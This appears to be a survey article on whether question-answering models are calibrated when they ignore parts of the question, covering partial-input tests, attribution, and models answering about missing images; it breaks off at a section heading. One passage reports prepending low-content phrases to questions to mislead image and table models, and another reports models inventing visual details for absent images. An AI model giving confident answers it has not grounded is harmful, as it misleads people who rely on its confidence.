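# Calibration of question-answering confidence when models ignore parts of the question

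## What calibration means when a model ignores part of its input

A question-answering model, today usually a large language model, takes a question and returns an answer. Many such models also give each answer a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that should equal the probability that the answer is correct. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right. People who rely on the answers need calibration because they use the confidence to decide which answers to check.

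A model can be well calibrated without using the question. Since at least 2016, researchers have found models that answer many questions correctly from the passage, the image or the list of options alone. Such a model's confidence can match its accuracy on ordinary test questions but differ widely from it when someone changes the questions.

### The parts of the input

Depending on the format, the input may contain a context (a passage of text, a table or an image), a list of answer options, or both, in addition to the question.

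In span extraction, the answer is a stretch of the passage. The best-known dataset of this kind is *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which has more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. The passage contains every possible answer, and the question determines which one is correct.

In multiple choice, the model receives the question and the labelled options, sometimes with a passage. The options themselves carry a good deal of information. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares twelve models on 2,576 medical questions with and without the options, and accuracy is 31.3 percentage points lower without them. Guessing explains some of that gap, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, reports that large models do much better than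 in free text when they reason after seeing the options, and attributes part of this advantage to their exploiting information in the options.

Free-answer questions have no list of answers to choose from and no passage to copy from. They are harder to use in calibration work because each answer must be marked right or wrong, and an automatic comparison may miss a correct paraphrase. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) excludes them for this reason.

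Visual question answering replaces the passage with an image. Early systems often chose their answer from a fixed list, such as the 3,000 most frequent answers in the training data.

### Confidence and calibration

The simplest confidence score comes straight from the model's own probabilities. Given an input x, a model f assigns a probability f(y | x) to each candidate answer y and returns the candidate with the highest one. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, use the name MaxProb for that highest probability:

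MaxProb(x) = max over y of f(y | x)

For multiple choice, Jiang and colleagues first divide each option's probability by the total over all options, so the values sum to 1. In one of their examples, the language model T5 was asked what process has oxygen and sugar as its products. It gave probabilities that round to 1.00 for the wrong option, "respiration", and 0.00 for the right one, "photosynthesis".

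One bad answer does not settle whether a model is calibrated, because calibration is a property of many answers together. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.8, we should expect 80 of them to be right. The probability that an answer is right is taken over a distribution of inputs and their correct answers, so it is undefined until we specify which questions we mean. Calling a model calibrated without specifying the questions is therefore incomplete, like calling a drug effective without naming a disease.

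In practice, calibration depends heavily on the questions. Kamath and colleagues trained a model on SQuAD and tested it on SQuAD and other question-answering datasets. At a MaxProb of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time elsewhere, so the same score understated its accuracy on SQuAD and overstated it on the other datasets. Newer models show the same pattern. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven language models to state their confidence, which averaged 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions from a law-school admission test, but nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and school reading comprehension.

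Adjusting the confidence afterwards does not remove the dependence. The correction methods that Guo and colleagues tested assume that the correction is fitted and tested on data from the same distribution. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, 2019) reported, from a large comparison on classification tasks, that the traditional corrections fall short when the data shift.

### What it means to ignore a part

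Write the input as a question q and a remainder r, which holds the passage, image or options. A model ignores the question if swapping it for any other question leaves the distribution over answers as it was:

P(answer | q, r) = P(answer | q′, r), for all q, q′ and r.

Here, a model ignores part of its input if changing that part, with all else fixed, does not change the output probability. This follows the definition of an uninfluential input in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018). The definition applies to the probabilities of all answers, not only the top one. If a new question leaves the top answer the same but lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the model has made some use of the question.

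Total neglect of this kind is an extreme case. The image model that Mudrakarta and colleagues examined had an accuracy of 61.1%, which fell to about 27%, or 44.3% of the original, when every question was emptied. The image alone was therefore enough for many correct answers, but more than half depended on the question. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) fed in questions a few words at a time and found behavior between total neglect and full use of the question. One of their models settled on its final answer by the halfway point for 40% of the questions.

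A model can also use most of a question and miss the one word that determines the answer. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", the model that Mudrakarta and colleagues tested correctly answered "very". It also answered "very" when they replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", and again when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking. The words "how" and "bricks" influenced the output, but the adjective did not. Ignoring a single condition is harder to detect than ignoring the whole question, because deleting the whole question would still change the answer and suggest that the model was reading it properly. It can matter just as much, for example when someone asks which of four drugs is safe in pregnancy and the model answers which is safe in general.

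An unchanged output is a fault only when the change to the input should have changed the answer. Replacing "big" with "large", for example, usually shouldn't. A model can also score well without the question and still use the question when it is there. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on grade-school science questions when shown only the answer options. It did far better with the questions restored, so it was evidently using them.

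### A calibrated model that never uses the question

A model that ignores the question but still answers correctly is usually relying on a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it classified new images well when they had the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing when the positions changed. Measuring accuracy on images like the training images could not have shown whether the network had learned position or shape. In question answering, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in a dataset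 but fails when the question is changed.

Calibration does not distinguish the two kinds of rule either. Suppose a model answers a 1,000-item multiple-choice test using only the options. It always picks the longest option and reports confidence 0.8. The test writers tended to word the right option more fully than the others, so the longest option is right on 800 items. The model is perfectly calibrated because it reports only one confidence value, 0.8, and its accuracy at that value is also 0.8.

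Now an examiner rewrites the questions but leaves the options unchanged. This changes the right answer on most items, and the longest option is now right on only 200. The model receives the same options, so it gives the same answers with the same confidence of 0.8, but its accuracy is now 0.2.

| | Right answers out of 1,000 | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
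| Original questions | 800 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Changed questions | 200 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The model is the same in the second row. Testing on ten times as many items from the original source would not have exposed the problem, because the shortcut works on those items. If a share s of the items has been changed, accuracy is 0.8 − 0.6s, and the model's calibration depends entirely on s.

Lowering the confidence does not solve this. Suppose half the items are original and half are changed, and an engineer sets the confidence to 0.5. The model is again perfectly calibrated on the mixture, but its confidence is 0.3 too low on the original half and 0.3 too high on the changed half. No other number helps, because the two versions of an item differ only in the question, and a score computed from the model's answer distribution is the same for both. A confidence score that is right for both versions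 has to depend on the question.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, prove a general form of this point. They consider several versions of each problem, with different amounts of evidence, and split the squared error of the confidence into two terms. The first is the error in a problem's average success rate. The second measures how far changes in confidence from one version to the next differ from changes in success rate. Calibration does not limit the second term. If confidence on every version equals the problem's average success rate, it is perfectly calibrated, but its squared error equals the variance of the success rates among the versions. For success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, that variance is 0.09. Li and colleagues vary the evidence and keep the question fixed, but the same algebra applies when the question changes.

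Even on the original items, a constant confidence also can't be used to tell the 200 wrong answers from the right ones. *Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022) describes a real system that came close to this. After a standard correction, its confidence on one dataset was between 0.1 and 0.5 for every answer, near the overall accuracy of 24.5%, with right and wrong answers mixed together.

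Among results for recent models, those in *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) come closest to the made-up figures. On 500 medical multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 reported an average confidence of 0.81 and had an accuracy of 0.83. The researchers then replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that option as correct. Accuracy fell by 0.64, to 0.19, but confidence fell by only 0.12, to 0.69. The confidence of Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, rose from 0.99 to 1.00 as its accuracy halved. The test is a little unfair to the models because the questions still contained enough information and only the options were deficient, so a careful reader might hesitate to choose "Insufficient information". That could explain some of the wrong choices, but hardly an average confidence of 0.69.

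There is also evidence that a model can be well calibrated while relying heavily on shortcuts. *The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) studied five older language models on text classification and counted a prediction as a shortcut when the words that most influenced it were also among those most strongly associated with the label. When BERT, a Google model from 2018, classified news stories by topic, 97% of its predictions met that criterion, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was only 0.01. The criterion probably counts some sound predictions as shortcuts, since "minister" is a fair clue that a story belongs under world news. On film reviews, BERT's shortcut rate was nearly as high, but its calibration was poor. The study supports the modest conclusion that a small calibration error is not evidence of a sound decision rule.

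### Four separate properties

An answer can be wrong, overconfident, or independent of the question, and a question can have no answer. Each of these problems can occur without the other three, but discussions of unreliable answers often conflate them.

A wrong answer isn't necessarily overconfident. If a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.6 and 60 are right, 0.6 was the right confidence for all of them, including the 40 it got wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested fifteen models and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated. A human tester with an accuracy of only 70.5% also placed in the top three for calibration, ahead of Gemini.

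A correct answer can be overconfident, because overconfidence is the amount by which a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy across all the answers given with that confidence. If a model gives ten answers with 0.95 confidence and seven are correct, those seven are as overconfident as the three wrong ones.

The 800 right answers in the example are not overconfident, and every question has an answer, but none of the answers depends on the question. Real systems produce such cases too. Mudrakarta and colleagues describe a program that answers questions about tables. When asked which nation earned the most gold medals, it chose an operation that takes the first row. This gave the right answer because the table happened to list the nations in order of rank. When other researchers altered the tables, the program's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

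A model can respond correctly to a question without an answer if it is allowed to say that there is none. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added over 50,000 questions to SQuAD that look answerable but have no answer in the passage. The correct response is to abstain, and a model that abstains for the right reason, with suitable confidence, has none of the other three faults. Kamath and colleagues point out that a question nobody could answer from the passage differs from one that a particular model would get wrong.

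"No answer" is ambiguous. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) sorts 800 unanswerable questions by cause and separates those whose answer exists elsewhere on the web from those that are ill-defined or rest on a false premise. A model may answer the first kind correctly from what it learned in training, even though the passage doesn't help, and low confidence would then be a mistake. Similarly, in *ConfidenceBench*, models tended to report 25% confidence on questions meant to be unknowable, even where they were right far more often than that.

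These distinctions limit what one can conclude from the medical test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues. On items whose correct option had been removed, most of GPT-5's answers were wrong, and as a group they were overconfident. The results don't show whether the answers depended on the question, because the wording of the questions never changed.

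## Testing whether a model uses the question

Researchers test whether a model's answers depend on the question by removing some or all of the question and checking how the answers change. This is called a partial-input test. They can train a new model without the question, which tests the dataset by measuring how well the rest of the input predicts the answer. They can also run an existing model without the question to measure how that model behaves. For more detail, they can count how many individual answers stay the same, or use attribution, which estimates how much each question word contributed to an answer.

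### Training a model on partial input

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained small neural networks on five reading-comprehension datasets after making either the questions or the passages useless. For a passage-only model, they paired each passage and its answer with a random question. For a question-only model, they scrambled the passage and put the candidate answers at random places in it.

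The bAbI dataset has 20 tasks, which a program generated from templates with a vocabulary of only 150 words. Models given the passage without the question exceeded 50% accuracy on 14 of the 20 tasks. They did much worse on SQuAD.

| Dataset | Full input | Passage only | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, task 2 | 100 | 86 | 17 |
| bAbI, task 3 | 39 | 60 | 22 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 52.2 | 41.8 |
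| CNN | 77.8 | 38.3 | 25.6 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 14.8 | 4.0 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD's, which are F1 scores. F1 gives partial credit to an answer that shares words with the correct one. In Who-did-What and CNN, the model fills in a missing name from a news story. Some of SQuAD's advantage comes from its format, because the answer can be any stretch of the passage. A model without the question therefore has many candidates, whereas a Who-did-What item has 3.5 names on average.

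On bAbI task 3, the passage-only model was right 60% of the time and the full model only 39%. The full model can't have been following the passage-only model's rule, or it would have scored 60% too. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a model trained on partial input is a different model. The partial-input model's success shows that the remaining input predicts the answer, but not whether a model with the full input relies on the same cues.

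In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this directly using natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, and one that also saw the first, the context, was right 91% of the time. The researchers then took examples that a simple model had got right, mostly ones where the second sentence seemed to reveal the answer, and edited the context to change the correct answer. They made 600 such edits, some of them in a related task about whether new information strengthens or weakens a claim. The model that saw the context was right at least 75% of the time on seven of the eight kinds of edit and 42% of the time on the other. It was therefore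 using the context most of the time, even though it could have learned to do well on its training data without it. In a small cluster of examples, however, it stayed highly confident in the original answer after the edit had made that answer wrong.

A dataset can still contain shortcuts when a partial-input model fails on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an example from the same inference data. The sentence "A boy is crying" appears in the training set labeled both "contradiction" and "implied", so a model that sees only that sentence can't do well. But when the other sentence contains "camera", the answer tends to be "contradiction", presumably because people smile for photographs. Only a model with the full input can exploit this pairing of words, and it can do so without understanding either sentence.

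A dataset that gives the answer away is still a reason for concern, because training on it does little to discourage neglect. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which is mainly about training models to refuse when an image is missing, derives the size of the incentive. Let L be the training loss, θ* the best model overall, and θ_text the best model among those that ignore the image. Then

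L(θ_text) − L(θ*) = β(D),

where β(D) is the information that the image carries about the answer once the question is known. If β(D) is close to zero, a model that ignores the image has almost the lowest possible loss, and the loss cannot reveal which kind of model the training produced. The same algebra applies to a question that adds little to the passage or the options.

### Running a trained model without the question

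A partial-input test of a large language model requires no new training. In a choices-only test, the tester deletes the question from the prompt and leaves the answer options.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models on three benchmarks, showing them the answer choices without the questions. Accuracy was significantly higher than always picking the most common answer letter would give in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 0.33, for Meta's LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. LLaMA-2 scored 0.585 without seeing the text. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and an early language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped. Each prompt also began with 5 to 25 solved examples, again without questions, from which a model could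 have learned such cues.

In 2025, Balepur and colleagues repeated the test without solved examples on twelve newer models, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All twelve scored well above chance without seeing the question. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.557 on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions that mostly have four options. Letting the models reason before answering raised accuracy in most of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when they saw the question, but in only 15 when they did not.

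The gap between a model's scores with and without the question is more informative than its choices-only score alone. The gap was wide on ARC and on the college-level benchmark MMLU. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered immediately, but the gap widened when they reasoned first.

Harder questions still have this problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 34% accuracy on SuperGPQA when a model sees only the answer options, where guessing would give 10%. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option questions about images, it reports 51% accuracy without the image or the question. The paper suggests that the growing use of language models to write answer options is making the problem worse.

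Some models lose most of their accuracy when most of the question is removed. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, cut 6,848 questions that require counting, arithmetic or comparison down to their first few words. Three models had F1 scores of 74 to 82 on the full questions, but only 4 to 11 when given just the first two words, such as "How many?". With the first five words, most models kept about a third of their correct answers. Some of the remaining correct answers were probably guesses, because one model given two words got 17.8% of the questions right when the answer was among the ten most frequent ones, and 4.2% otherwise.

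Al-Negheimish and colleagues emphasise how much of their performance the models kept, particularly on questions with shuffled words. With every word out of place, the stronger models still had F1 scores of roughly 35 to 61. Because a shuffled question still contains all its words, these scores are evidence that the models made limited use of word order, which is a milder fault than ignoring the question. The results probably differ from those of the image model that kept 44.3% of its accuracy on empty questions because a passage full of numbers allows many different sums, whereas a banana in a picture has one likely colour.

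Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, tested whether models could still answer items after some feature was removed. If a model answers an item correctly both before and after the removal, the item can be solved without that feature, barring a lucky guess. One such model is enough to show this. If the model answers incorrectly after the removal, the feature may still be unnecessary, because another model might succeed without it. When they shuffled the words within each sentence of the passage, the language model BERT kept 78.5% of its score on average over ten datasets, so most of the items it could solve did not require grammar.

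Elazar and colleagues describe another weakness of removing the question. The model's training data may not have included inputs without a question, so if its answer changes, the cause may be either the missing question or the unfamiliar form of the input.

### Counting the answers that stay the same

A model's accuracy can stay the same when the question is removed, even if many of its answers change. A model that scores 60% both with and without the question may be right on the same items each time or on quite different ones. Comparing its answers item by item shows which is true, and also shows whether its wrong answers changed.

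In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) applied this test to the 10,042 public validation items of HellaSwag. When they removed the text the model is supposed to continue, leaving only the four endings, about 68% of predictions stayed the same on average. Replacing the text with "Lorem ipsum" filler gave similar results, so the blank space was not the main cause. The table shows the share of items in each category for four of the models. The two small models scored each ending by its probability, while the two large ones saw all four endings and named their choice.

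| Model | Same answer, right | Same answer, wrong | Right only with the text | Right only without it | Different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Pythia (1B) | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| OLMo 2 (32B) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Llama gave the same answer with and without the text on 69% of items. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance. Llama's accuracy was 0.62 with the text and 0.47 without it, so independent answers, with the wrong ones spread evenly over the three wrong endings, would have agreed on about 36% of items.

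The 68% figure may overstate how often the models ignored the text, because when three endings are nonsense and one is sensible, a careful reader would pick the sensible one with or without the text. The researchers, with help from a language model, judged that 85% of the items contain utterly implausible wrong endings. Such endings don't explain agreement on wrong answers as easily. When Pythia was wrong with the text, it gave the same wrong answer without it 72% of the time, and when it was right, it gave the same answer 70% of the time. Its choice seems to have depended mostly on the endings in both cases. The repeated wrong answers also count against memorization as the main explanation, since a model that had memorized the test would have repeated the right answers.

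How the researchers elicit the answer also matters. OLMo 2 kept 74% of its answers when they compared the probabilities it gave to the endings, but only 50% when it saw all the endings and named one. The dataset matters a great deal too. On Winogrande, where the two options are single words, removing the question lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 from 0.59 to 0.50, which is chance.

Elazar and colleagues avoid blank inputs altogether by swapping in a part from another example. For reading comprehension, the model keeps its question but receives a random passage, so the correct response is nearly always "no answer". They look only at items where the model originally gave a substantive answer, and define attentiveness as

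attentiveness = (answers that change after the swap) / (substantive answers before the swap).

Researchers checked 50 swapped examples per dataset by hand and found that the answer should indeed have changed in 92% to 100% of cases. This test evaluates the full model using only its outputs. It showed that reliance on one part of the input varied mostly with the dataset. Surprisingly, as the researchers added more solved examples to the prompt for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the model's accuracy on the ordinary test rose but its attentiveness fell.

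Replacing a single word in a question can show whether a model ignores that word. Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question about an image with an irrelevant noun, such as "tweet" or "copyrights". The model still gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

All these counts use only the top answer, so a tester interested in calibration should record the confidence along with it.

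### Attribution

Counting unchanged answers shows which changes to the question had no effect, but a twelve-word question can be changed in many ways. Attribution estimates how much each word contributed to the answer, which narrows down which changes to test.

Mudrakarta and colleagues used a method called Integrated Gradients. It starts from a baseline, which here is the same image with an empty question, and moves in small steps towards the real question. This is possible because the network represents words as vectors of numbers. At each step, the method calculates how fast the probability of the answer changes with each word's vector, and it adds up these rates along the way:

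IG_i(x, x′) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

F is the probability of the model's answer, x is the real question, x′ is the empty one, and α runs from 0 to 1 as the input moves from the empty question to the real one. The contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). If an answer has probability 0.3 with the empty question and 0.9 with the real one, the words' contributions total 0.6. A word that never affects the output has a contribution of zero.

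Attributions are uninformative when the model gives the same top answer to an empty question as to the full one, and Mudrakarta and colleagues left those items out. But these are the items where the model is most likely to be ignoring the question, so it makes sense to run the model on empty questions first and use attribution on the rest.

For the image model, the words with the most weight were usually generic ones such as "what", "how", "there" and "doing", while informative nouns often got very little. To check this, the researchers deleted every word except those that most often had the most weight. The model kept more than half of its original accuracy with only the word "color" left in the vocabulary, but it had kept 44.3% with no words at all.

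A better check used the attributions to predict what would make the model fail. The researchers put phrases with no content in front of each question, some made of words with high attribution and others of words with low attribution.

| Phrase before the question | Attribution of its words | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.1 |
| "in not a lot of words" | High | 35.5 |
| "in not many words" | High | 32.5 |
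| "what is the answer to" | High | 31.7 |
| "tell me" | Low | 51.3 |
| "answer this" | Low | 55.7 |
| "answer this for me" | Low | 49.8 |

When a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly with all three phrases, accuracy was 19% for the high-attribution group and 46.9% for the other. The same attack on the program that answers questions about tables reduced its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while harmless phrases reduced it to 27.1%. So the attributions had identified words that strongly influenced the output. The attacks also show that a model can neglect the important words of a question while being misled by unimportant ones.

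The researchers looked at 1,000 earlier attempts to mislead a model that reads passages by adding a distracting sentence to the passage. The attempts failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question, and 40% of the time otherwise. This result is weaker but supports the same conclusion.

Integrated Gradients needs access to the network's internals, which companies usually do not give to outsiders. LIME needs only the outputs. It deletes words from a question in many combinations and fits a simple model to the results. In *How much should you ask?*, Basaj, Rychalska and colleagues (2018) applied LIME to 800 SQuAD questions that a model had answered correctly. They then deleted words one at a time, starting with those given the least weight, a procedure close to input reduction. The model still answered "sedimentary" when "What type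 of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?" was cut to "type". In 32% of cases, the shortest question that still got a correct answer was a single word. This scoring was generous, counting an answer as correct if it contained at least one word of the right one. The passages probably helped as well, because a short text about rocks in the Grand Canyon is unlikely to mention more than one type of anything.

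### From success without the question to ignoring it

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has it, as Srikanth and Rudinger's editing experiment showed for smaller models. A capable current language model may also work out from the options what the question must have been, which is another reason not to conclude that it ignores the question when given it.

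In 2024, Balepur and colleagues tested whether models can infer a missing question from the options by asking each model to write a question that fit the options and then answer it. Accuracy on ARC and MMLU was about the same as with the ordinary choices-only prompt. In a sample of LLaMA-2's responses on ARC, the model wrote an answerable question and chose the correct option in 43 cases. In 42% of these, its question had the same meaning as the original. When it chose a wrong option, its question never matched the original. The researchers also tested for memorization with prompts that a model could answer only if it had seen the test before, such as prompts with four identical options. The models rarely beat the baseline on these.

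In the 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues used models that write out their reasoning, so the researchers could read how the models arrived at a choice. In 180 ARC traces written without access to the question, the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements, looked for patterns and guessed at the missing question. They sometimes relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. When a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of traces with a correct answer and 9% of traces with a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

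These traces are evidence that choices-only success often comes from knowledge and inference rather than from a flaw in the options. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the written reasoning reflects what the model did. The traces passed three standard checks, including one where the researchers planted a cue and looked for mentions of it, but Balepur and colleagues treat them only as soft evidence. They also can't rule out that some questions had leaked into the training data, although no guess repeated an original question word for word.

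Shallow cues explain some of the successes. One item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat) and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

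Calibration depends less on how a model gets the answer from the options alone than on whether it uses the real question when it has it. A model that reconstructs the most likely question from the options and answers it, regardless of what it was asked, will be as badly miscalibrated on unusual questions as a model that picks the longest option. Choices-only accuracy doesn't show whether a model does this, and is more useful for finding suspicious items. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice benchmarks, flags an item when at least two of three strong models answer it correctly without the question. Using a single model gives similar trends but more noise.

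### Questions about images that are not there

The largest recent partial-input test removes the image and keeps the question. The problem is the same with the parts exchanged, because a model that answers from the question alone will give the same answer to every X-ray. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent four leading models the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images and without mentioning that anything was missing. They define a benchmark's mirage score as

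mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

Guessing raises these percentages. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that is 80% accurate with the images would get a mirage score of 62.5% by guessing at random without them. MicroVQA has 1,042 questions about microscope images, each with five options. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of 71%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both accuracies lowers the score to 57%.

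Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images, and the models they tested described visual details without expressing doubt over 60% of the time on average. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave a number for a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate of such answers to between 90% and 100% for most models.

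When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 subject categories, better in 5 and equally well in 2. They suspect that a model answering as if the image were present uses patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. Benchmark designers often look for compromised questions by asking a model to guess, and because accuracy drops under that instruction, they will miss some of them. The choices-only figures from 2025 may be too low for a similar reason, since those prompts explained the task and told the models they could use any strategy. Balepur and colleagues call their figures a lower bound.

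Asadi and colleagues also trained a model on partial input. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading image models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like the results from the passage-only models of 2018, this is a finding about the dataset. The wording of the questions predicts the answers so well that a high score is not evidence that a model read the X-rays. The other models may still have used the images, and Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never do.

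Their remedy is to delete every question that any of the models under comparison answered correctly without the image. This removed 74% to 77% of three benchmarks. Lucky guesses inflate that share. If three models guessed independently among five options, 49% of sound questions would be deleted. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* found that at least one of five models could answer 46% of questions without the image, a figure that lucky guesses may also inflate. On the questions left in MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4%, which is below chance. A plausible explanation is that the model often repeated the answer it gave without the image, which was always wrong on these questions.

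### Detecting such answers one at a time

A partial-input test describes a model's behaviour over many questions, but a radiologist looking at a single X-ray would like to know whether the model used that image to answer. Researchers have begun to look for signs of this inside the model.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activations of two open models. They needed examples of answers that ignored an image the model had been given. No one can observe this directly, so they ran each question with and without the image. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the answer a mirage. If, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer, they labelled its answer with the image as genuine. They set the remaining cases aside. To keep the probes from just learning the topic of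 a question, they also built pairs from paraphrases of one question about one image, where one paraphrase led to a mirage and the other did not.

On these pairs, probes that read the main stream of activations were right 57% to 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier that saw only the text of the responses was right 45% to 67% of the time, so the activations seem to contain some information that the text does not, though on one medical benchmark the margin was only about one percentage point. Probes that compared the activations with and without the image were right 71% to 97% of the time, but they require running the model twice. The labels also came from comparing the same two runs, which may explain part of these probes' higher accuracy.

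The probes worked best on radiology questions whose wording contains few clues. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text alone and one in which it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They note that their labels are heuristic and their evidence is correlational.

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) examine the model's input without looking inside the model. A separate, fixed network measures how well the image matches the question, and the system withholds the answer if the match is poor. On 19,004 samples that included unrelated and blank images, 14 models had mirage rates of 57% to 75%, and the check reduced the rate to 7.5%. The check works well for failed uploads and wrong files, but it can't catch a model that receives the right X-ray and ignores it, because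 the image still matches the question.

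## Writing altered questions and deciding what confidence each deserves

Deleting the question shows how much a model can answer without it. To find out whether the model's confidence depends on the question, a tester also needs altered questions. An alteration can preserve the correct answer, change it, or make it impossible to determine. The right confidence differs between these cases, so the tester has to decide which one applies before running the model.

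### One question in every variant

Take the passage "Ada drafted the report on Monday. Ben reviewed it on Friday." and the question "When was the report reviewed?" Suppose a calibrated model gets 95% of such easy questions right.

| Question | Correct answer | Right confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "When was the report reviewed?" (original) | Friday | 0.95 |
| "On what day was it reviewed?" | Friday | 0.95 |
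| "When was it drafted?" | Monday | 0.95 for Monday, at most 0.05 for Friday |
| "When was the report?" | Monday or Friday | About 0.5 for either day |
| "When was it printed?" | Not stated | Near 0 for either day, 0.95 for "not stated" |
| No question | Unknown | About 0.25 for any one answer |

Some of these figures depend on assumptions about where the questions came from. If the tester made items like "When was the report?" by cutting the main verb from equal numbers of questions about drafting and reviewing, each of the two days is right half the time. The 0.25 in the last row is correct if the missing question was equally likely to ask who drafted the report, who reviewed it, when it was drafted, or when it was reviewed. If all the original questions asked about days, the figure would be 0.5.

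Changes to the passage work the same way. If we add "Cara paid the invoice on Tuesday", the answer is still Friday. If we remove the passage, a model that guesses a working day will be right about one time in five, assuming people review reports equally often on all five days.

The same type of edit can give a question a new answer or leave it with none. Swapping a name turns "What did Ben do?" into "What did Ada do?", which has a new answer, but it turns "When did Ben review the report?" into "When did Ada review the report?", which has none. So the makers of UNK-VQA, a set of altered questions and images that *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) analyses, labelled each pair as answerable or not after the edit.

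### When the answer stays the same

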